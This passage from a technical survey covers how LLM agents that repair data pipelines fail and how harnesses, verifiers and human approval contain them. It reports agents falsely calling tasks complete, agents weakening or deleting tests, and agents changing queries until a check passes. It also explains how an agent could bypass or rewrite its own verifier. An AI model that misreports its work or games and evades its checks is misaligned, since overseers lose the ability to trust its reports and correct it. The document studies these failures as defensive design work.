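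Some of the apparent errors may come from the benchmark's labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. In some, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5, since superseded, matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

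A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), avoids this problem by creating the failures itself. It replays the start of a successful run, inserts one error and lets the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only the cases where the inserted error turned success into failure, so the cause is known from the intervention. The benchmark contains 12,326 failures.

On 300 of its text cases, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step 80.3% of the time with GLM-5.2, and even the simple reading method found it 69.7% of the time. Clearer labels may explain part of the improvement over the older benchmark, and planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Their method identified the type of error in only 34% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that finds the right step but misunderstands the error may still choose the wrong repair.

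Models can explain failures well when they can investigate and the question is broader. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), a judge model ran code and tests to classify the causes of failures on a software benchmark. With GPT-5.2 Codex, an older OpenAI model, as the judge, agreement with human reviewers was 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 among the reviewers themselves. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's own failure to a defective task, and being able to run code didn't help every model.

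Long logs make diagnosis harder. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, April 2026) tested whether agents could install software-analysis tools and run them on real projects. One agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 used all 120 of its permitted rounds trying to build the tool WALA. It switched between build systems and Java versions and tried version numbers that didn't exist, but never worked out that the machine had no C++ compiler tools.

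The researchers built an agent that shortens the log after each action, works through fixed stages and requires evidence that the analysis ran. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 94% of 35 tasks, against 77% for the best existing agent. Across four models, all since replaced by newer ones, the averages were 79% and 57%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from shorter logs, because the other two features changed as well.

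### Testing diagnoses by changing the run

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, treats each diagnosis as a guess to test. It splits the log of a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan. For each part, a model names a likely mistake and writes a correction, which can be a clearer instruction to one agent or a revised plan. DoVer restores the run to that point, applies the correction and lets the agents continue.

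The corrections fixed 18% of failures on web-research tasks, 28% on general assistant questions, and 49% on a set of maths problems run with a different agent framework. On the web-research tasks and assistant questions, DoVer confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the diagnoses, leaving at least 40% unresolved. A diagnosis counts as refuted only if the agents follow the correction and still fail. If they ignore it, the diagnosis remains untested.

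As with the extra memory, a rescued run is weaker evidence for a diagnosis than it appears. A revised plan can work around a mistake without removing it, or add information that would have helped whatever the cause. Ma and colleagues also found failures that any of several corrections could repair, so a failure may not have a single cause. Agents also vary from run to run, so some would succeed on a second try without any correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore call for a comparison with unedited reruns and a measurement of how faithfully the system restores a run. They found no existing method that reported this measurement.

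*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a responsibility score by replacing steps one at a time, and looks for the smallest change that repairs the run. When the system can't execute the later steps, a model predicts what would have happened, so the result is another untested judgment.

### Build failures at SAP and test failures at Westermo

Faults often recur within a company, which makes them easier to diagnose. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* examines all 76 failures over six months in the pipeline that builds and delivers SAP's HANA database. These failures had only 18 distinct causes. The two most common were failed checks and compilation errors that other teams had to fix, so an explanation was useful mainly for identifying whom the engineer should contact.

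GPT-4o found the job where the failure began in 64 of the 76 cases. In ten of the 12 misses, it reached the right job but then made up another one, which a different part of the system tried to open. When given a description of the pipeline and its log format, it found the right job in 74 cases.

Suggesting a repair was harder. The researchers counted a suggestion as exact if it contained the right actions and no unnecessary ones.

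| Information given to the model | Exact | Right, with extra work | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log only | 13 | 13 | 50 |
| Log and pipeline description | 15 | 21 | 40 |
| Log and engineers' instructions | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Log and records of past failures | 70 | 4 | 2 |
| All of the above | 69 | 5 | 2 |

The 70 exact repairs overstate how well the system would handle new failures, because the researchers built the database from the same 76 cases, so it already contained the correct solution to each one. In real use, a database that started empty would have no record of a cause the first time it occurred. With 18 causes, at most 58 of the 76 failures (76%) could have had an earlier match. The result is better evidence that the model can recognise and copy a known repair than that it can find a new one.

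The model also sometimes added steps when told to follow a record exactly, and some of these were wrong and needed manual correction. For recurring failures, the researchers plan to look for a matching record and apply its solution before calling a model.

In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that explains test failures at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment that tests its devices every night. When a test failed, the agent, based on OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.4, collected logs from several devices and wrote a report. Six employees, all intended users of such reports, assessed reports on two real failures.

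People who read the agent's explanations found the evidence section among the most useful parts, because it pointed them to relevant log entries even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the section on the agent's reasoning unnatural and suggested hiding it by default. They also found the stated confidence hard to interpret, and some incorrect timestamps made log entries difficult to find.

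They also warned that a plausible wrong diagnosis can keep influencing an investigation after the engineer has put the report aside, which can make it worse than no diagnosis. If the agent describes something as normal, one participant said, "you might not even think about looking there."

The team also ran a single agent and a group of specialised agents 30 times each on both failures. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost 7 US cents per report, while the group took about 130 seconds and cost about twice as much. Neither got consistently better ratings. The single agent reached the same conclusion more often, but as Jansson and colleagues note, it could have been repeating the same mistake. The study had no independently established causes to check the diagnoses against and didn't time engineers working without the reports, so it can't show that the diagnoses were right or that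 they saved time.

### When models explain their own mistakes

An agent whose repair fails may explain convincingly where it went wrong even if its judgment is poor. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. After each attempt, Lee revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

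DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, and in the passages Lee read, the word usually referred to its own reasoning. Yet it matched only 23% of the answers correctly when given no hints about their source, the lowest score of the six models and below the 33% expected from guessing. Its average confidence was 88%, the highest of the six. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and used the word in 18 of 96 explanations. Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

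Lee calls this "confession without correction", but the experiment didn't test whether explaining a mistake helps a model avoid it next time. Every attempt took place in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier explanations. The model most ready to name its bias was also the least accurate, but three texts on one topic are little evidence of how common this is.

Zheng and colleagues give another reason to be careful with a model's own account. They trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from the internal activity of small open models as they read a transcript. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an old model, the classifier was right on 48% of short transcripts, while the model's own answers were right on 14% at best. Some of that gap may exist because the classifier learned from labelled examples that the model didn't have. Still, a model's internal activity can contain information that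 its written answer leaves out, and an engineer can't see that information by reading the answer.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu studied a personal assistant in which errors and explanations circulated for weeks. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses models from eight providers and sends messages and digests to its user. It has more than 4,000 automated tests and 827 further checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while all these tests and checks looked normal.

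Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The live machine behaves differently from the test machine | 1 | A monitoring script stopped at an invalid character and stayed off for seven days |
| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software drops an error or its cause | 5 | A summary left out checks that had crashed and reported that all was well |
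| A model turns faulty input into a false report | 4 | An error page became an industry analysis |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | 8 | Nobody scheduled a finished job, so it never ran |

The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent had written "task complete" in its notes file. The software reserved that filename for a control signal and treated any text in the file as an instruction to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies. The 60-day case was the failed disk backup described earlier. Investigators tested and rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. Wu found that the length of a silence depended less on how complicated the code was than on how far the fault was from anything that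 monitored it.

Wu calls the fourth mechanism "fail-plausible": a system turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false output. The industry analysis came from a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes:

1. A malformed character in a web page cut off a request to a model.
2. The service returned an error, HTTP 400.
3. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that the script used for data, so the script saved it as if it were a finding.
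4. A second model, asked to find themes in the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

None of the tests failed. The most important repair was a single instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel, which kept them out of the data. A better explanation from the second model would not have helped, because nothing in the input reliably showed that the errors came from the model's own system.

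In another case, a system alert remained in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model gave invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third case, after a model call failed, an ordinary script sent leftover headings as a weekly review and falsely recorded that a model had written it. The fabricated answers that Kaynar and colleagues described began similarly, with bad data that looked valid.

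A repair agent could introduce errors into its own input in this way. Eshun and colleagues' design stores each episode for later diagnoses, and SAP's system prompts its model to follow past records exactly. If the stored records include untested explanations, the agent may use a wrong diagnosis as evidence for the next one.

Wu also questions the search for a single cause. Nearly every incident combined a trigger (such as the malformed character) with a design flaw that spread the error and a gap that hid it. All the faults that recurred had received only a one-off repair. For example, the team added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool left out the same line in eight others. An accurate diagnosis that stops at the trigger can still leave the system just as vulnerable.

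Wu checked whether the existing audit could have prevented the first 15 incidents. It could not have fully prevented any of them, although it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered the kind of problem that occurred. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases.

The sample could include only failures that got past every check, so the 0% does not show that audits prevent nothing. The 87% is the operators' judgment about future faults, not a count of recurrences that the checks stopped. Together, the figures support the narrower conclusion that explaining past failures carefully can help stop similar ones but provides little protection against new kinds.

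The study also covers only one system over eight weeks and omits failures that nobody had noticed by the end. The system's operators classified the incidents themselves, without independent coders. One of the two operators was an AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, which also helped write the software, the incident reports and the paper. Wu's account of the failures is therefore partly a model's explanation too, although the incident reports and code are public for others to check.

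Working with Claude also affected how the team investigated failures. Wu writes that an AI collaborator tends to match symptoms to plausible repairs very quickly. In one incident this led to five repairs in a row, when copying a single file would have solved the problem. The team now requires a full account of how the fault spread before anyone changes the code.

### Using explanations without relying on them

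The most practical benefit is faster triage, meaning that an engineer can more quickly decide where to look and whom to call. Whether this saves time overall depends on how often the diagnosis is right and how costly a wrong one is. If a correct diagnosis saves $s$ minutes and a wrong one wastes $c$, explanations save time on average when the share of correct ones, $q$, satisfies

$$q > \frac{c}{s+c}$$

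Neither company study measured how much time a diagnosis saves or wastes, but suppose, for illustration, that a correct one saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 15. The agent must then be right more than 43% of the time to save time overall. None of the five models that Zheng and colleagues tested was that accurate at locating the exact step in long transcripts. If links to the relevant log entries let the engineer reject a wrong diagnosis within five minutes, the threshold falls to 20%, which all five models would meet. Providing evidence can therefore help more than slightly improving the diagnosis.

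Explanations can also form an audit trail that lets someone reconstruct a repair months later. The harness itself should save the original log, the tool calls and the changed settings, because the agent's explanation may omit or misstate them. Ordinary code can check that any log line the agent quotes exists. The harness can also label each diagnosis as untested, supported or refuted, so that a later reader or agent doesn't mistake a guess for a finding.

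Even a diagnosis that passes the stronger test explains only why the step crashed. In the taxi example, an agent could prove that zone 0 had overloaded one task, then spread the rows over 40 tasks and finish the join within the original memory limit. Its explanation would be correct, but the district totals would still be missing 4 million trips.

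## Checks outside the model: invariants, withheld results and reversible changes

An invariant is a property that every correct output must have, so an output that breaks it is certainly wrong. If every taxi trip starts in one of the city's districts, the district totals must add up to the number of trips. The pipeline read 10 million trips, but the totals in its report add up to 6 million. Checking the sum would reveal the 4 million missing trips, even if nobody knew why they were missing.

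The harness can pass this finding to the model as a warning, but the model may still publish the report. If the harness withholds the report instead, nothing the model writes can publish it. RADAgent's file checks already overrode the model's claim of success, but they tested little beyond whether the files existed and had a basic structure. An invariant can also test what the files contain.

In the price file, for example, the number of prices in the sum must equal the number of rows the supplier sent. Reading the file as Latin-1 and skipping the unreadable rows each leave 900 prices from 1,000 rows, so this check would reject both repairs. It would accept dropping the unreadable bytes, which keeps all 1,000 prices but can damage names in the file.

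### The count identity

An invariant can also test a service whose records the agent can't see. Suppose a catalogue holds 240 human tissue samples, 40 of them from the liver, and an agent requests the number of human liver samples. The service returns only a number. The harness can then request the number of human samples not from the liver and the total number of human samples.

Every human sample is either from the liver or not, and none is both, so the first two counts must add up to the third. If $N(F)$ is the number of records that meet a set of conditions $F$, and $C$ is one further condition, then

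$$N(F \land C) + N(F \land \lnot C) = N(F)$$

A correct service returns 40, 200 and 240, so the first two counts add up to the third. A service that ignores the tissue filter returns 240 for all three queries, so the first two counts add up to 480 instead of 240.

The harness can run this test without a reference answer, but the test doesn't give the correct count. A failure shows only that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and the wrong one may not be the count the agent wanted. For example, a service that ignores the word "not" returns the correct count of 40 for liver samples, then returns 40 again for samples that are not from the liver. The counts add up to 80, so the test fails and the harness withholds a correct answer.

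The identity also assumes that the catalogue stays the same between queries and that every record lists a tissue. If ten human samples have no tissue recorded, a database may leave them out of both groups, so the two counts, 40 and 190, add up to 230 instead of 240.

### Warning the model or withholding the number

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, a system that uses this identity. The researchers first sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs tested for page size returned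 fewer records per page than requested and did not report an error.

SilentGuard tests the identity for every condition in a query. If the test fails, it resends the query. If the second result also fails, it removes the number from the response and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. It accepts a final count only from a query that passed. After rejecting two answers, it reports the count as undetermined on the agent's behalf.

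The system has similar exact checks for other operations, such as testing that each record in a list meets the filter. It also learns rules from earlier clean responses, for instance that a value is always positive. A learned rule may be wrong, so SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples on which the rule held. It withholds a result that breaks a learned rule only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. No learned rule in the experiments had that many, so these rules only triggered warnings.

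The main experiment had 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 synthetic records, with six types of silent fault that persisted however often the agent asked. The seven open models were three from Meta's Llama family (4 Maverick, 4 Scout and 3.3 70B), Nemotron 3 Ultra, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-120b. In runs with a fault, they gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time without protection and 1.7% with SilentGuard. Their accuracy on fault-free tasks was 84.9% with or without it. For the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, SilentGuard reduced the rate of wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but they may not notice more faults. Without protection, Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs, the highest rate of the three.

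Further runs with the open models separated three ingredients: evidence that the count is wrong, permission to abstain, and enforcement by the harness.

| Set-up | Wrong answers under faults (%) |
|---|---:|
| No protection | 74.0 |
| Permission to abstain, no check | 73.3 |
| A judge model blocks suspicious counts, without the check's results | 70.8 |
| The check's result as a warning | 70.1 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 |
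| A judge model blocks suspicious counts, with the check's results | 6.1 |
| SilentGuard | 1.7 |

The judge could do almost nothing without the extra queries, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. The agents noticed the warnings but gave a number anyway. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Explicit permission to abstain helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, the share for the worst open model was 3.7%.

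Hiding the failed count also matters. A variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible let through 8.8% wrong answers from the open models and 33.9% from the GPT-5.6 models. About half of the open models' errors came from agents that kept changing the query until some version passed, then reported its count. This is the retry problem again, because the count was correct for the changed query but didn't answer the original question. SilentGuard reduces this problem by requiring the accepted query to have at least as many conditions as any other query in the run.

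The GPT-5.6 models could also run the identity test themselves. When told to, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of runs with a fault, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. With SilentGuard, accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers by abstaining, and it rarely recovers the right one. Under faults, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, withholding is better than no protection when

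$$\lambda > \frac{16.4 - 2.4}{74.0 - 1.7} \approx 0.19$$

Almost any use of the numbers meets that condition. If a quarter of calls are faulty, an unprotected agent answers 90% of questions and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it answers 67% and gets 3.3% wrong.

Automatic repair looks like a better option at first. In another variant, the harness recalculated a failed count by other routes, and 57.3% of answers under faults were right and only 3.0% wrong. By the same calculation, a wrong answer would have to do about 44 times as much harm as a right one does good before withholding was preferable. But the researchers had designed the repair for those faults. They then wrote six new types and ran the harness on 216 cases without a model:

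| | Right | Wrong | Undetermined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

The repair had labelled 49 of its wrong counts as verified. A user couldn't have distinguished them from the right ones.

An agent can still recover if it can make the request another way. On nine real APIs, the researchers gave the open models documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The improvement came from comparing the request with the API's published list of parameters, which worked just as well without the count identity. This check rejected the wrong name before the query ran, so the agent could correct it.

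Repeating the call works better than SilentGuard for brief faults. On the ToolMaze tasks where a silent fault affected only the first call, a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second response completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. The same method got 74.4% of answers wrong when faults persisted in the counting tasks. It also repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

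### Errors that keep the sum right

All 53 of SilentGuard's wrong answers on the new faults came from errors that left the identity true. For example, a catalogue that treats "liver" as the beginning of a word might wrongly count 15 samples labelled "liverwort". It would then return 55 liver samples and 185 others, which still add up to 240. An API that answers every query from the same false data also passes. The researchers built one, and the full check flagged only 2.8% of its answers.

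Invariants can miss errors in data pipelines too. If an agent joins taxi trips to zones by drop-off point instead of pick-up point, every trip still belongs to one district and the totals still add up. The totals also add up if half of the trips never arrived. Such an invariant compares parts of the data with each other, so it can't catch an error that all the parts share. To detect the missing trips, the harness needs a number from another source, such as the supplier's count of the trips it sent.

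### Limits on damage

Some wrong results will therefore pass every check, so a harness also needs to limit what a bad repair can do. Five controls are common, and each guarantees less than its name may suggest.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and merge | Readers get all of a run's new tables or none | Each table changes in one indivisible operation, and nobody merges work based on a failed run | Whether the tables are right |
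| Protected inputs | The source tables are the same after a repair as before | Every write goes through the platform | Whether the agent used the right source |
| Retry budget | At most a fixed number of attempts | The agent can't reset the counter, and no other software retries | Whether any attempt is right |
| Idempotency key | A repeated write takes effect once at most | The service remembers the key, and every retry carries it | Whether the write is right |
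| Rollback | Stored data returns to an earlier state | Someone saved that state in full and may restore it | What people or programs did with the bad data |

### Data branches and verified merging

Tagliabue and Greco's prototype, described earlier, runs on a platform called Bauplan. Bauplan gives every pipeline run its own temporary branch and merges that branch into production only if the run succeeds and the owner's tests pass (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, 2026).

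Without the branch, a taxi pipeline that crashes between its two steps leaves a new table A beside an old table B. Each is valid by itself, but a dashboard that combines them shows wrong figures without raising an error. The merge avoids this because it only updates the catalogue's record of which files are current, so all the tables can change together.

Sheng and colleagues assume that the storage software can replace a single table in one indivisible operation, and their design relies on this. They tested the rest of the design with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that break its rules. Alloy found one, in which a run crashes after writing table A but before writing table B, and its branch stays open for debugging. An agent starts a new branch from there, does other work, and merges the result into production. Readers then see the new A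 with the old B, which the design was meant to prevent. Hiding failed branches might solve this, but it would also stop agents from reusing completed steps.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GitLake*, leave the problem to future work. They also report that users of the platform create hundreds of thousands of branches a week and that 95% of branches take no more than about 80 milliseconds to create. A harness can therefore create a fresh branch for every repair attempt with little delay.

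The verifier tests the branch, but another run may change production before the merge. If that run replaces the zone table, for example, readers could get a combination of tables that no verifier has tested.

### Protected inputs and retry budgets

On Bauplan, agents read and write tables through the platform and never handle the stored files directly. An owner can withdraw the agents' permission to merge into production. A failed repair then leaves the original trip data intact for the next attempt.

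Write protection stops an agent from changing a table, but not from using other data instead. When RADAgent's input was corrupt, for example, the agent substituted a different file. Bauplan records the state of the data and a copy of the code at the start of each run, so a harness could compare the inputs before and after a repair and escalate if they differ.

*Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) is a design proposal without experiments in which ordinary code limits the model to a fixed number of attempts, such as three. If all of them fail, the code halts the automated process, saves the failed attempts and errors, and flags the case for engineers. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) limits agents on one benchmark to 24 steps and 20 rollbacks per task.

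Software can exceed such a budget if several of its layers retry. If the harness allows three attempts, and the library that sends its requests tries each one up to four times without reporting the retries, the service may receive 12 requests. Attempts within the budget can also do harm, since three attempts at a payment can charge a customer three times.

### Writes that are safe to repeat

When a request to write data times out, the sender can't tell whether it succeeded, was lost or is still in progress. In the earlier example of the 1,000 duplicated rows, the request had succeeded. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. If a service receives the same key again, it returns the first result without repeating the action.

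Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry can't replace an idempotency key. Suppose an agent always completes a lost request within ten minutes, which means it must resend the request within that time. If the original is only delayed and takes effect after 11 minutes, every check until then gives the same result as if the request were lost, so the agent resends it and both copies take effect. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long.

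Giving every copy of a request the same key ensures that at most one takes effect, and resending until the service confirms ensures that at least one does. This requires the service to act on each key only once, return the original result for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Li then tested agents on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment, and compared 25,930 runs with a ledger of what had happened. The nine models tested were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

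| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models (%) |
|---|---:|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 0.5 |
| The request was still in progress | 56 |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74 |

The strongest models checked before retrying, which was enough in the first case. Checking couldn't help in the second, and in the third no error appeared. When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% in tests of four of the models. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in progress caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or invented a new key for the retry. A harness can prevent both mistakes by attaching the key itself.

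Waiting worked when the delay was short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right outcome in 99% of runs, but with delays of up to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84%.

Some protective software made things worse. A layer that silently retried failed requests cut the share of runs with exactly the intended effects from 72% to 50%. Another layer told agents that it would check before any retry, and GPT-6 Sol then asked a person for help less often. Its duplicate rate for requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer couldn't detect those requests either. The agents' reports didn't reliably reveal duplicates, since agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that had one.

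Keys can also expire. The framework in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores them for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later would repeat the action.

A key can also block a repair. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe and rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. Suppose a pipeline under the same rule uses the date as its key and writes last night's prices with 100 missing. The corrected batch needs a new key, and the harness must also remove the first batch, or the table will contain both.

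### Rollback

Bauplan keeps earlier versions of every table, so an owner can restore one even after an agent deletes it. But if the pipeline publishes wrong taxi totals at three in the morning and an engineer restores the old table at nine, other tables calculated from it in between will still contain the wrong totals, as will the report a city planner downloaded at eight.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. The planner's download violates the third condition.

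Restoring a saved copy can also destroy good work. In 48 small trials, Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file and then undo the edit, sometimes after another writer had changed the file too. Restoring the whole saved file always recovered the original text but erased the other writer's changes. A method that merged the two versions kept changes made to separate paragraphs and stopped without choosing between changes that overlapped. The trials used simple text files and no simultaneous edits. For pipeline tables, the harness can at least refuse to restore an old version if anyone has written to the table since the repair.

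When a system can't restore the exact earlier state, it may be able to compensate, for example by refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes the agent system SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. A refund doesn't undo everything, because the customer was without the money for a time. There is no real equivalent of a refund for an email that has been sent.

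Restoring the agent's own memory can make it repeat actions. An agent that returns to a point before it made a payment may pay again, because its memory no longer includes the first payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payment after a rollback. The harness therefore has to keep the record of outside actions when it resets the agent. Few systems face these problems yet, since *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

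### Who controls the verifier

In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, an engineer registers the verifier with the platform, which runs it independently of the agent. The verifier can be short. For example, Bauplan lets an owner declare that a column may not contain missing values, and the platform will not save any table that breaks the rule. This rule on the price column would have stopped the Latin-1 repair but not the repair that skipped 100 rows, because the remaining 900 all have prices.

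Writing a good verifier takes knowledge of the task. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that a system can't infer the correct result from a tool call alone. In their invoice task, checking only that the row exists would accept a row with no amount, so their verifier also compares the invoice number and the amount. Someone has to write such a check for every task. Their verifier can also return "unknown", which is useful when a new record may take time to appear.

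The guarantee that published tables pass the verifier is useful only if the agent cannot edit the verifier. Otherwise, the agent could replace it with a function that always returns true, and every table would pass. An agent could do this without bad intent. As noted earlier, agents assigned to repair software tests sometimes weakened or deleted them.

An agent that controls when a verifier runs can bypass it. A sample script in the GitLake paper runs a pipeline, calls a verification function and merges the branch if the function returns true. If an agent writes that script and has permission to merge, it can leave out the verification call and merge anyway. The check is binding only if the platform calls the verifier and the agent has no other way to merge.

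The data the verifier uses also needs protection. If the verifier compares each district's total with last week's and reads both from the agent's branch, the agent could change last week's totals along with this week's, because it can write to that branch. The verifier should read last week's totals from production.

A verifier that the agent cannot alter can still make the same mistakes as the agent. In O'Neill's design, the model that writes a new program for reading the data also judges, in a fresh session, whether the program's output fits the documentation. If the model misread the documentation when writing the program, it may well misread it the same way when judging the output. However, the model cannot release its own work, because an approved fix becomes a proposed code change rather than going straight into production.

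Sometimes the verifier has to change. If the supplier renames the price column, a verifier that looks for the old name will reject even a correct repair, and the pipeline will stay down until someone updates the verifier. An agent can draft the update, but if it can also deploy it, the agent is again setting the test that its own repair has to pass.

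## What people should decide, and how well they can

An agent that needs a new verifier can draft one and leave the approval to a person. The protection this gives depends on how well that person judges the draft. The same is true of every other repair that a harness holds for a person to decide on.

People can oversee repairs at different points. If they must approve a change before it takes effect, a good decision prevents harm, but work is delayed until they decide. Reviewing the change afterwards avoids that delay, but a bad repair does damage until somebody notices. When the agent can't resolve a failure, it escalates to an engineer and hands over the logs and a record of the repairs it has tried.

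Ordinary code should trigger the escalation, because agents often don't stop by themselves. The harness can escalate when the agent uses up its attempts, when it proposes the same repair twice, or when a check returns "unknown". It should also escalate when two different repairs pass every check, because the check results then give no basis for choosing between them.

### Which repairs need a person

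Approval is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed repair is harmful, $h$ the share of harmful repairs that the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from a harmful repair, and $D$ the cost of the delay and the reviewer's time. Leaving aside good repairs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, approval pays when

$$p\,h\,L > D$$

Suppose 5% of repairs are harmful and each approval costs €100. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful ones is worth having if a harmful repair costs more than about €3,300. For a reviewer who catches 14%, the threshold is about €14,300.

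Changing an analysis parameter often meets this condition, while adding memory within a limit rarely does, because it shouldn't change the output. The agent can still try a parameter change on a data branch, and needs approval only before publication. If a change recurs, the owner can approve a rule for it once. For the price file, the rule might be to read this supplier's files as Windows-1252 whenever UTF-8 fails, and to stop at any price that isn't a number. Code can then apply the rule at night without a model or a person.

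Irreversible writes, such as payments and emails, need approval beforehand because a later review can't undo them. The approver has to see what the write will affect, including whether the target is the live system or a test copy. Making the write reversible is better where possible, because it then doesn't need approval beforehand.

Edits to a check also need approval, even when most of them are sensible, because one bad edit weakens the protection against every later bad repair. The reviewer can test the new check by giving it an output known to be wrong, such as the price table with 100 missing values, and confirming that the check rejects it. Wu calls this sabotage validation. It revealed that 67 checks in the personal assistant had been running empty code, and therefore passing, for months.

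Repeated repairs of the same step are harder to classify, since each one may be harmless. If a join needs extra memory four nights in a row, somebody should find out why, but stopping the fourth run would achieve nothing. The harness can let it finish and open a task for the morning. To detect the pattern, the harness has to count repairs over weeks. The daily limit on attempts that many designs use never triggers for a step that needs one repair every night.

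An approval gate doesn't help with results that no check covers, because no failure or rejected output prompts anyone to look. Every security flaw that Bai and colleagues confirmed by hand was in output that had passed its functional tests. Somebody has to read a sample of such outputs. An owner can also require approval for the first few repairs of any step whose only check is that it finished.

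### A failure at 3 a.m.

Suppose the taxi report is due at 8 a.m. At 3 a.m., while the engineer on call is asleep, the joining step crashes because the supplier has replaced the pick-up column with two columns with unclear names.

The rule forbids the agent from publishing a new join key without approval, but the agent can do almost everything else. It joins the trips on each candidate column in a separate branch. Both tables pass the checks on columns and row counts, so the harness escalates the choice. At 7 a.m. the engineer finds the two sets of district totals beside last week's, looks up the supplier's notice and approves one. The tables already exist, so the merge takes moments and the report is on time.

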